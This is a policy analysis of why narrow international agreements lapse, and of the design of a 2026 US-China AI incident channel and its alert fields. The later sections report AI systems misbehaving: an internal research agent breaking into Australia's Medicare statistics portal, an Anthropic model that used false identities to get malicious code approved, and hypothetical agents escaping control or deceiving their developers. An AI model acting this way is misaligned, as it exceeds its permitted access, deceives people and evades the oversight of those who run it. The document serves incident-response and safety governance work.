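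The war did damage the contract. In May 2022 Ukraine stopped accepting gas at Sokhranivka, an entry point behind Russian lines, because it no longer controlled the equipment there. About a third of the gas had come that way. Gazprom refused to reroute that gas through Sudzha, the other entry point, and paid only for the gas it shipped, so Naftogaz went to arbitration. The remaining gas kept flowing, even during the fighting in August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia and captured the measuring station at Sudzha.

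By the time Gazprom stopped deliveries through Ukraine on the morning of 1 January 2025, the European Union had replaced most of its Russian pipeline gas. Ukraine had said since 2023 that it would not renew the transit contract, and attempts to find a substitute arrangement, such as relabelling the gas as Azerbaijani, had failed.

Traders had known the date for five years, and most EU customers had other supplies ready. Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova that relied on free Russian gas, was hit hardest and lost its heating and hot water in midwinter. Slovakia had earned fees from the same route, and its prime minister, Robert Fico, threatened to cut electricity supplies to Ukraine.

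The gas contract's expiry let Kyiv end the arrangement without breaching it or facing a claim for damages. The gas could then keep flowing only if both sides signed a new deal, and no Ukrainian leader wanted to sign one with Gazprom in wartime. Signing a new deal with an enemy is much harder than continuing an old one, so a safety channel that needs renewing every few years could fail even if both governments were still content to use it.

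### Broken over who is covered: the prisoner cartel of 1862

On 22 July 1862, during the American Civil War, the two armies signed an agreement on exchanging prisoners, known as a cartel. John Dix negotiated it for the Union and Daniel Harvey Hill for the Confederacy. They set a rate for each rank, with a captain worth six privates and a colonel fifteen. Captors were to release prisoners within ten days. If one side held more than the other, it sent the extra men home on parole, meaning they promised not to fight until their own side had released someone in exchange. Each side appointed agents to keep the accounts.

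The cartel even had an insulation clause, which required the two sides to keep releasing prisoners while they discussed any disagreement about its terms.

For about ten months the prisoner exchange cartel largely emptied the prison camps. But the negotiators had written it for two armies of white soldiers. From January 1863 the Union recruited Black men in large numbers, many of whom had escaped from slavery. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, had already announced that his government would hand over captured Black soldiers who had been slaves, and their white officers, to the southern states. The states could re-enslave the men and execute the officers for inciting a slave revolt. The Union held that the cartel covered everyone in Union uniform. It stopped exchanging officers, and by the summer general exchanges had ended too.

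The sides also accused each other of cheating on paroles. After the Union captured Vicksburg in July 1863 and paroled almost 30,000 Confederates, the Confederate agent declared many of them exchanged without the Union's agreement, and some were soon fighting again.

The Confederacy later offered to exchange free Black soldiers but not those it regarded as its citizens' property. In October 1864 Robert E. Lee repeated that exception to Ulysses S. Grant, who refused. General exchanges resumed only in early 1865, when the Confederacy dropped it. By then almost 13,000 Union prisoners had died at Andersonville, a camp in Georgia.

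The quarrel over Black soldiers probably stopped the prisoner exchanges, and the Union's growing advantage in numbers then made it easier to hold out. Some historians give more weight to military advantage, because the Confederacy was running out of men and exchanges helped refill its ranks. Grant made that argument in August 1864, but the exchanges had broken down in 1863, before he commanded all the Union armies.

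The clause about continuing through disagreements did not help, because it assumed that both sides agreed on who the deal was for. AI could produce a similar gap within months. Suppose two governments agree to report accidents involving models above a certain size, and then a much smaller model, or a published one that someone in a third country has altered, breaks into a hospital's computers. Negotiators cannot list every future case, but they can agree in advance to report doubtful cases first and argue afterwards about whether the deal covers them.

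### Valued deals as threats

If a deal matters much more to one country than to the other, the country that needs it less can threaten to suspend it. Suppose a deal is worth 10 a year to country B and only 1 to country A. If A suspends it, A loses 1 a year and B loses 10, so B would be better off making any concession that sets it back less than 10 a year. If the deal is worth 10 to both, A can still suspend it, but it would lose as much as B, and B can reasonably expect A to give in first.

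Making a deal more useful to one side gives that side more reason to keep its promises, as in the repeated game, but it also gives the other side more to take away. The clearest example is the Indus treaty, which allotted about four-fifths of the basin's water to Pakistan, according to *After Abeyance*, from the Indian think tank NatStrat. Indian politicians were complaining about that share within weeks of the signing. By suspending the treaty, India escaped limits it disliked and frightened a country whose farms depend on the rivers. In 2022 China likewise withdrew from counternarcotics cooperation with the United States, where drugs were killing far more people than in China.

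Such threats have a mixed record at best. China got its forensic institute removed from the American list, but nineteen months after India suspended the treaty, its demand about terrorism was still unmet. Even so, a leader facing an angry public may only need to be seen acting, and an existing deal is easy to suspend.

There is good evidence, however, that mutual dependence deters states from breaking off limited deals. Neither Moscow nor Kyiv shut the gas route through Ukraine while both still gained from it, even though either could have done so quickly. Russia also backed away from its threats over Barents Sea cod and the space station, which would have hurt Russia too if carried out.

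Dependence protects a deal less than it seems to. It can fade, as Europe's dependence on Russian gas did once Europe found other suppliers. It also protects only the parts of a deal that both sides need, so Russia could drop the inspections in New START and keep the limits that capped the American arsenal. And a leader may end a deal at a loss because the loss makes the gesture more convincing, as South Korea's president did when she closed Kaesong at the expense of South Korean companies.

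Threatening to withhold incident alerts would be a fairly poor way to pressure a rival, since without an alert the rival could mistake an accident for an attack. An exchange of testing methods is easier to use as leverage. If American laboratories supplied most of the useful methods, Washington could suspend the exchange and lose little, and Beijing would know it. The two sides could reduce the temptation to suspend it by starting with methods on which they are about equally advanced, though that would leave out some of the most valuable ones.

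### Early signs of an ending

Several warnings recur in these cases, often months or years before the end.

- **A routine meeting does not take place.** Russia postponed the New START commission three months before it suspended the treaty. The Indus commission had not held its yearly meeting for almost three years when India acted.
- **The checks stop while the main promise continues.** New START lost its inspections and then its data, and the inspections at Istanbul slowed long before the grain corridor closed.
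- **The parties quarrel over how to settle quarrels.** India and Pakistan spent more than six years on whether an expert or a court should hear the same complaint.
- **One side calls the bargain itself unfair.** India asked to rewrite the Indus treaty two years before setting it aside.
- **An end date approaches and nobody is negotiating.** This was true of both the gas contract and New START.
- **Officials start to talk about the "atmosphere".** China used the word in 2023 to explain an unanswered call and in 2024 to explain the halt in arms control talks. It usually means that the next meeting depends on something outside the deal.

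A suspension meant as punishment can come with almost none of these signs. China ended eight kinds of contact in one day, and the only warnings were its public threats about Pelosi's trip. Anyone monitoring a safety channel would therefore have to monitor the wider relationship too.

The signs can also be false alarms. Russia cut back its work in the Barents Sea fisheries commission in 2025, but the quota agreements continued. A missed meeting is a good reason to ask the other side what has changed, but not to start withholding one's own notices.

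## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2024–2026

The United States and China have let one AI dialogue lapse. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while China sent officials from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

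In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify this. The statement was probably easy to make, since neither government was likely to want a machine to launch its missiles. In mid-2026 Asia Society still counted the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

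The Geneva talks never had a second round. Asia Society writes that they did not continue after the American presidency changed in January 2025, mainly because the officials who ran them had neither technical expertise nor authority over advanced models. That probably explains it in part, but Biden also held no further meeting in his remaining eight months in office. The two governments had not announced a date for one, so the talks ended without a cancellation.

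### The restart in 2026

China announced a new government dialogue on AI as one of the results of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The US government issued no matching statement in the following weeks, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the Americans were less prepared. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first such talks under Trump.

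The expected agenda went beyond safety. Asia Times reported that protecting intellectual property would be near the top at the September summit, along with the risks of advanced models. Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

Officials held the first session on 20 September, during trade talks between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade team. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent hoped the two sides would reach a common understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and hostile non-state groups. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the session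 had taken place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments published separate statements, the American one as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines from both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
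|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | "Established" | Agreed on |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

According to CBS News, the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording and that countries could continue to discuss the matter. China did not adopt the term, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's English report on the agreement, refers only to "artificial intelligence".

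Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses people at almost everything. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so for now the two texts cover the same systems. A later American government might define the term more narrowly, and an official who wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could then argue that the model responsible was not a super intelligence.

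The White House may also have called the dialogue "established" too early. It said the same weekend that a new Board of Trade had begun work (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but China's commerce ministry dated the board's first meeting to 13 November, seven weeks later (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

Both governments promised only to set up an incident channel. Unlike the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, neither government's statement requires anyone to report anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

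Xinhua's Chinese text lists the AI agreement seventh of eight results, after tariffs and drug enforcement and before the arrival of two pandas at Atlanta's zoo. It also reports that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. An accident involving a military AI system could fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to know beforehand which channel to use.

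### What November produced

The September session was too short to settle details. A Chinese official involved in the talks said the two governments had left specific questions for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television. The piece called for the governments to agree in the next round on how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should follow if a government failed to report one.

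Details of the November meeting remained unclear. On 8 October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, referred him to the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The foreign ministry had itself led the Chinese side in Geneva. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he hoped would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

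Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. As of 25 November, there was no public report that the dialogue had held its own session or that the channel was open. Officials may have met quietly around the summit, but if so, they apparently agreed on nothing they wanted to announce. A delay of a few weeks would not mean much for a new body, as the Board of Trade's slow start suggests, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But the silence could also mean that the dialogue has lapsed, since the Geneva talks ended without an announcement.

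The summit did produce an understanding about military AI. Bessent, who called it one of the main achievements of the trip, described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on his account alone.

It goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent described its scope in different ways. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Some warships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The broadest version might require a sailor to take part each time such a gun fired, while the narrowest would probably not cover the gun at all. Human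 involvement is also vague, since it could mean approving every target or only approving the plan for an attack that machines then carry out.

### The quarrels around the Shenzhen summit

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | China protests to Bessent about new American trade restrictions |
| 10 | Bessent sets out his hopes for the AI dialogue |
| 12 | Jensen Huang resigns as head of the chipmaker Nvidia |
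| 13 | The Board of Trade meets for the first time |
| 16 | The US Commerce Department tightens chip controls |
| 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 | Bessent describes the understanding on military AI |

Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in data centres abroad. A Chinese developer had trained a model on rented chips that it could not legally import. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own.

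Nvidia also faced a scandal over alleged spying. The New York Times had reported that Huang had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless and a smear. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. American officials said before the summit that Trump did not plan to raise the matter, and Bessent confirmed afterwards that it had not come up. Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) quotes Ker Gibbs, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, predicting that the scandal would be "in the room" anyway.

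Accusations of theft and hacking, such as September's accusation that American models had been copied, are more closely related to the channel's own work. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Asia Society warns that Chinese operations against American infrastructure make AI-enabled hacking an especially sensitive subject.

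The channel would probably deal with hacking more than anything else. Bessent's examples of shared dangers included runaway agents and hostile groups in cyberspace, and both OpenAI incidents of 2026 were break-ins. If Beijing announced that a Chinese agent had escaped and entered an American network, officials in Washington might suspect that China was inventing an accident to excuse an attack. They would have the same suspicion without a notice, but a prompt notice with technical details would at least give them something to check.

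### A safety channel inside a trade negotiation

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published before the September session, Thorbecke (2026) argued that the two governments should insulate AI talks from their economic contest. She opposed trading tariff truces or access to chips for safety promises, because the dangers cross borders with or without a trade deal. In her view, the governments did not need to trust each other as long as each could see enough of what the other feared, and what it was doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming a reason to race ahead recklessly.

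Ten days later, the AI session took place inside a trade round. This does not necessarily contradict her advice, because governments can discuss two issues at the same meeting without exchanging concessions on one for concessions on the other. Bessent had left the chip limits out of his proposal for an alert system, and there is no sign that China offered safety measures in return for chips. The trade talks also gave the AI dialogue a powerful sponsor. Asia Society says the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had authorized Bessent to lead, so without them there might have been no AI dialogue.

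Still, the arrangement makes it easy for trade disputes to disrupt the AI talks. In a call on 6 November between He, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, China expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to China National Radio. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it breaks down, the officials who have been negotiating the AI channel would also have to threaten each other over tariffs. They would find it hard to keep the two conversations apart, and a government that walked out of the trade talks might stop the AI talks without intending to.

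A dispute over Taiwan could have the opposite effect, sparing the trade talks while closing other channels. After Nancy Pelosi's visit in 2022, China cut military, climate and police contacts with the United States but not trade talks. An AI channel within the trade talks might have survived, while one run by the armed forces might not have. Beijing may not make the same choice again, but moving the channel out of the trade talks would not protect it from every dispute, and some of the alternatives have a worse record.

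The channel has few of the safeguards that have protected other narrow deals. Neither government has announced permanent technical staff or a regular schedule for the talks, and neither promised in its statement to continue them during other disputes. The leaders also made the channel very visible by announcing it at a summit, so an angry president could attract plenty of attention by suspending it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

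The events of November are somewhat encouraging. The new chip controls did not stop the summit, and neither government is known to have made the AI talks conditional on ending the controls. But Trump and Xi had other reasons to meet, including trade and China's role as host of the regional summit. They were also on unusually good terms. Ng reported that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. The incident channel had not yet begun its task, so only the willingness to talk about it had survived.

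Bessent went further about the military understanding, saying that the two countries' competition had "nothing to do" with their agreement to keep humans involved. He may be right, because the understanding requires no exchanges that an offended government could suspend. Each side only has to restrain its own forces, and each has its own reasons to do so, since commanders rarely want weapons that can start a battle without their orders. But without required exchanges, neither country can easily see whether the other is complying. If Washington came to believe that Chinese drones were choosing their own targets, it could quietly let American drones do the same, ending the understanding without a formal announcement.

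### What each government wants the talks to become

The two governments settled on a small channel partly because they disagree about anything larger. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, and on 18 November he urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI. But he has also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about export controls and blacklists. According to Thorbecke, Yuyuan Tantian warned before the September talks that Washington might use safety as another way to hold back Chinese technology.

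On 28 September a journalist suggested to China's foreign ministry that the new mechanism followed the American approach. China had long wanted broad multilateral rules, including ethical guidelines, while the United States preferred to deal only with safety and warnings. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not say whether China had changed its position. According to the Russian agency Sputnik, he repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but added that China was also willing to talk to the United States. China describes the bilateral talks more warmly in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

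Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Kratsios also rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

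Such a drift is close to what Yuyuan Tantian asked for, since its third aim for November was to place AI governance in a wider framework with more countries taking part. The two governments could still exchange warnings despite this difference, but it could keep them from meeting if China kept putting the UN on the agenda and the United States took that as a reason to stay away. They could reduce the risk by giving the incident channel its own short agreement, like the 1988 one on missile launches.

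### Can the agencies follow through?

The channel needs offices that can run it, even if both leaders want it to work. Asia Society worries most about what it calls the expertise-authority gap, meaning that the agencies that understand advanced models are not the ones that can give orders about them.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others voluntarily let it examine theirs, but it cannot block a release. The White House forced out its new director in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for early talks with Beijing. The Treasury has Trump's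 support but a small staff and little experience with AI.

China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces all have some responsibility for AI, but none clearly has the power to judge how dangerous an advanced model is. Companies do not fill this gap. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model they released over the previous year.

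Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one or two years to build something durable. That seems reasonable for an agreement on testing models, but an incident channel could start sooner. A duty officer can pass on a warning without knowing how to evaluate a model, as long as someone with technical knowledge can explain the accident and someone with authority can approve the message quickly. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could try cooperation first while the federal government moved more slowly. A state could help experts get to know one another, but it could not speak for the American armed forces in a crisis.

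Secrecy is another obstacle to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed. An executive order of June 2026 asks American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain powerful models before release, so that security agencies can test the models' hacking abilities. The test used to decide which models qualify is secret because officials fear publishing it would reveal what the United States knows about attacking and defending computer networks. American officials therefore could not show it to their Chinese counterparts. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological dangers might be an easier place to begin, since neither government wants an AI model to help a third party build such weapons. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, but under top-secret conditions. American officials could probably tell the Chinese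 which dangers they test for, but much less about their methods.

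## What an AI incident alert between rivals would have to contain

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not publicly defined an incident. Scott Bessent has described two different triggers for an alert. In September 2026 he proposed alerts about incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported. On 10 November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Only the September wording would clearly cover criminals using a French model to attack banks in both countries, while only the November wording might cover an American AI agent breaking into a Chinese weather service.

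The governments also have not said who will staff the line, how fast each side must act or what should follow an alert. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an American think tank proposal by Elmgren and Koh, would give the line to civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. The State Department would run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. China's foreign ministry would run the other end with the country's internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh want technical staff to receive notices without waiting for political leaders. This may be hard in Beijing, where officials have avoided answering crisis calls before the leadership settles its position. One reason for a new line is that, by their account, a call on the existing defence link takes 48 hours' notice to arrange.

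Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. That makes it easier to agree on but leaves the receiver free to ignore a warning. It would help to give the receiver a small duty to confirm within an hour that a technical officer has read the notice, and to say when it will next be in touch. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also propose that the two sides review each incident afterwards. Their model is the US–China maritime safety meetings, though China suspended those for 20 months after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

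### Six fields and what they give away

A first notice has to be short enough to send before anyone knows the cause. Six fields would probably be enough: the time, the type of system, what it did, which networks it affected, whether it has stopped, and what the sender wants the receiver to do.

The time field should give when the behaviour began and when the sender noticed it, so that the receiver can search its own logs. It needs a single time zone. Australia's prime minister dated the Medicare breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), while government documents put it early on 19 June. Both dates can be right, because it was still the morning of 18 June in California. A rival can tell from the delay between the start of the behaviour and its detection how closely the developer watches its agents.

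The alert would have to give the type of system, mainly so the receiver can judge whether other copies could be doing the same thing. "Internal research agent" would partly help the receiver judge this without disclosing the model's name, size or abilities. Even this phrase may reveal that the developer has an unreleased system.

A description of what the system did is the most useful field in the alert and the most dangerous to send, because someone could use an exact account of a break-in to repeat it. The sender could list the traces left behind, such as network addresses and file names, and withhold the method. But if the weakness is in the receiver's server, the receiver's engineers need to know the method to fix it.

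The sender can easily name the affected networks when they all belong to the receiver, although it then admits to having been inside them. Naming networks in other countries is harder. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three more Australian government systems might have been compromised. If Washington had passed that list to Beijing before Australia had secured the systems, it would have shown a rival where an ally was vulnerable. The sender could instead name only the receiver's networks and add that it is informing other owners separately.

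Governments will be most tempted to exaggerate when reporting whether an agent is contained. A government that reports an agent is still running also admits that its developer cannot stop it, and the receiver might respond by blocking all traffic from the sender's cloud companies. The form should therefore allow "unknown" as an answer and require a time for the next update.

In the last field, the sender asks for help or restraint. For example, it might ask the receiver to save its logs, fix a security flaw or delay retaliation for twelve hours. No request should stop the receiver from protecting its own systems, because a request to leave an infected server running, for instance, would look like an attempt to keep spying.

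### The Medicare breach, written as a notice

In November 2026 an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes them in enough detail to fill in the form.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Began about 18:00–19:00 UTC on 18 June 2026; developer recorded it by 12 August |
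| Type of system | Internal research agent without the usual safeguards of public models |
| Behaviour | Made a server carry out instructions through a public web page, with no password; read program files and settings; created a small test file and read it back |
| Networks | Medicare's statistics portal, after a failed attempt to get data from another Australian health body |
| Contained? | Developer found no sign of continuing access, deleted data or access to patient records |
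| Request | Close the hole; compare server logs with the developer's evidence |

OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, contained much of this and offered a briefing. The company sent it at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where the public can report security flaws. Agency staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

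About 92 days passed between the breach and that point. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and then another 29 days to write to Australia. A government hotline could have saved most of the last nine days and a strict reporting law most of the 29, but only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened the longest delay.

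If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and OpenAI had told Washington on 12 August and Washington had sent an alert the next day, Beijing would have heard eight weeks after the break-in. If OpenAI had waited until 10 September, as it did with Australia, Beijing would have heard after twelve weeks.

Beijing might also have received no alert. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response", and a test file on a statistics server doesn't meet that definition. Bessent's September wording might exclude it too, since the agent apparently took no personal data. Yet Chinese officials could easily have mistaken the breach for espionage, and a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings should cover such a case.

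### What companies must report at home

A government can pass on only what it knows, and it relies on companies to tell it about most AI accidents. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds that American and Chinese rules are converging on prompt reporting of serious incidents. The rules share that aim, but they differ in who must report and what triggers the duty.

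| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Main triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | Disrupted critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency services office | Injury or death after theft of weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
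| China's cybersecurity incident rules (in force since November 2025) | Operators of networks, to regulators and in some cases the police | Damage above set levels, such as a leak of data on a million people | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; up to 4 hours for most others |
| OECD common reporting framework (2025) | Anyone, voluntarily | Actual or plausible harm from AI | None |

OpenAI has signed the EU code. If the Medicare breach had happened in Europe and counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company would have had five days to report it after learning of its model's involvement, or until about 17 August. California's law would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, about 72 hours according to GCSP, but it applies only to events the law covers.

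Although the Chinese rules require much faster reporting, they are written mainly for the victim of an incident. They would oblige a Chinese hospital to report a serious intrusion within hours, but might not oblige a Chinese AI company to report that its agent had entered an Ohio hospital's systems. They are still a good model for a first notice because they let an operator that does not yet understand the cause send the basic facts first and the rest later. The form also has room for suspected causes, clues about the attacker and requests for help.

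The gap between fast Chinese reporting rules and slow American ones is dangerous. If an American agent did serious damage in a Chinese network, Beijing could know within hours that someone had broken in from an American address, but Washington might not learn for weeks that the intruder was a research agent. The channel therefore needs a second kind of message, which a government that finds a suspicious program can send to ask whether the other recognises it. In November, Bessent spoke only of alerts from the side whose model caused the trouble. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents let either side request information as well as give it.

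To answer such a question, the US government would need a way to reach the night staff of every major AI developer. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system left out companies.

The OECD framework has no deadline and nobody enforces it, but it could supply a common vocabulary. It lists 29 items to record about an incident, only seven of them compulsory. Elmgren and Koh suggest it as one basis for a shared template. An urgent notice should use only a handful of the 29, because an officer who has to describe a model's training data before sending the notice will probably send it too late.

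### Telling an accident from an attack

A runaway agent can leave traces that look just like a spy's. The Medicare agent wrote a small file to the server and read it back, as human attackers do to check whether they can leave tools behind. Another model, made by Anthropic, created false identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. A counterintelligence officer who saw only those messages would have little reason to suspect an accident.

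The opposite danger is that a government caught spying will blame a malfunction. Elmgren and Koh would exclude incidents clearly attributed to a state from the channel and forbid arguments there about who was responsible, to keep it from filling up with accusations. But on the first day nobody may know whether a state was responsible, so governments cannot use this rule to decide which notices to send. It would be safer to accept every notice and agree that none gives the sender immunity. The receiver could still investigate, expel the program and retaliate if the story turned out to be false.

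The timing of an alert is a partial test of the sender's honesty. A spy loses access by announcing an intrusion that the victim has not found, so an alert that arrives before the victim notices anything is fairly believable, much more so than one that arrives an hour after the victim complains. The test fails if the intruder has already copied what it wanted, because it then loses little by confessing. In that case the victim would have to compare the sender's logs with its own, and a sender that refused to share any would deserve suspicion.

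Some accidents require an immediate alert. Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) describes a scenario in which an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The United States would want to tell China at once that the drone's actions were unintended. In another scenario, an AI system from a third country starts gathering money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, and China calls the United States for help. A channel limited to civilian accidents with a country's own models would cover neither scenario.

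Companies will not always know first, either. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points to state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them. An agency may be reluctant to report such a discovery to a rival because the notice could reveal the agency's surveillance methods.

Many notices together also reveal more than each does alone. After fifty of them, a rival could work out which American developer was slowest to detect its own failures and which kinds of server that developer's agents could enter. The governments could promise not to use notices for intelligence, but neither could check that the other kept its promise. Leaving out company names would give better protection, as long as the sender's own staff knew which company to call.

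### How serious is serious enough?

If the threshold for sending an alert is high, the line might carry a message only every few years, and neither side would know how to interpret the silence. Important messages could get lost among the rest if the threshold is low. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident should be escalated beyond the national level. They propose a common framework that would still let each country respond under its own laws.

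Their framework is meant for many countries. For two rivals, the decision can be put more simply. Let p be the chance that the other side will discover the event and mistake it for an attack, M the harm such a mistake would do, h the harm the other side could still prevent if warned, and c the cost of sending the notice, including any secrets it reveals. The sender should send it if

p × M + h > c

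In two invented cases, M is 1,000 and c is 5. In the first, an agent reads some harmless files on a rival ministry's server. There is little left to prevent, so h is 0, but p is 0.05, and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, ten times the cost of a notice. In the second, a model deceives its developer inside a sealed laboratory. The rival is very unlikely to find out, so p is 0.001 and the result is 1, well below c. California's law could require a report of the laboratory case but would not require one of the ministry case. That threshold may be sensible for protecting Californians, but rivals who copied it for a channel between them would report the wrong events.

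Nobody can measure p or M, and a government may underestimate the chance of being misunderstood because it knows its own intentions. It could roughly follow the formula with a simple rule of sending a notice whenever a system has entered the other country's networks or could soon reach them, whatever the damage so far.

The rule could produce many notices as companies run more agents. Suppose it led to 600 a year, six of them urgent. At two hours each, handling them would take 1,200 hours, less than a full year's work for one person. A greater risk than the workload is that an officer who reads 99 dull notices for every urgent one will skim the urgent one too.

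Separating urgent notices from routine ones would reduce that risk. Elmgren and Koh propose three levels of use. They also distinguish informal, ongoing information sharing from formal reports prompted by a particular event, a distinction they take from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body. In a simple version, urgent notices would come by phone call and minor ones would go into a monthly summary. The summary could include near misses, which aviation regulators have long collected because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. It could also show that several small failures had the same cause, which is hard to see when each is examined alone.

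A government might still hide an embarrassing incident in the monthly list. The receiver should be able to demand an immediate explanation of any entry, and the two sides should revise the threshold at least every few months.

### Drills and test messages

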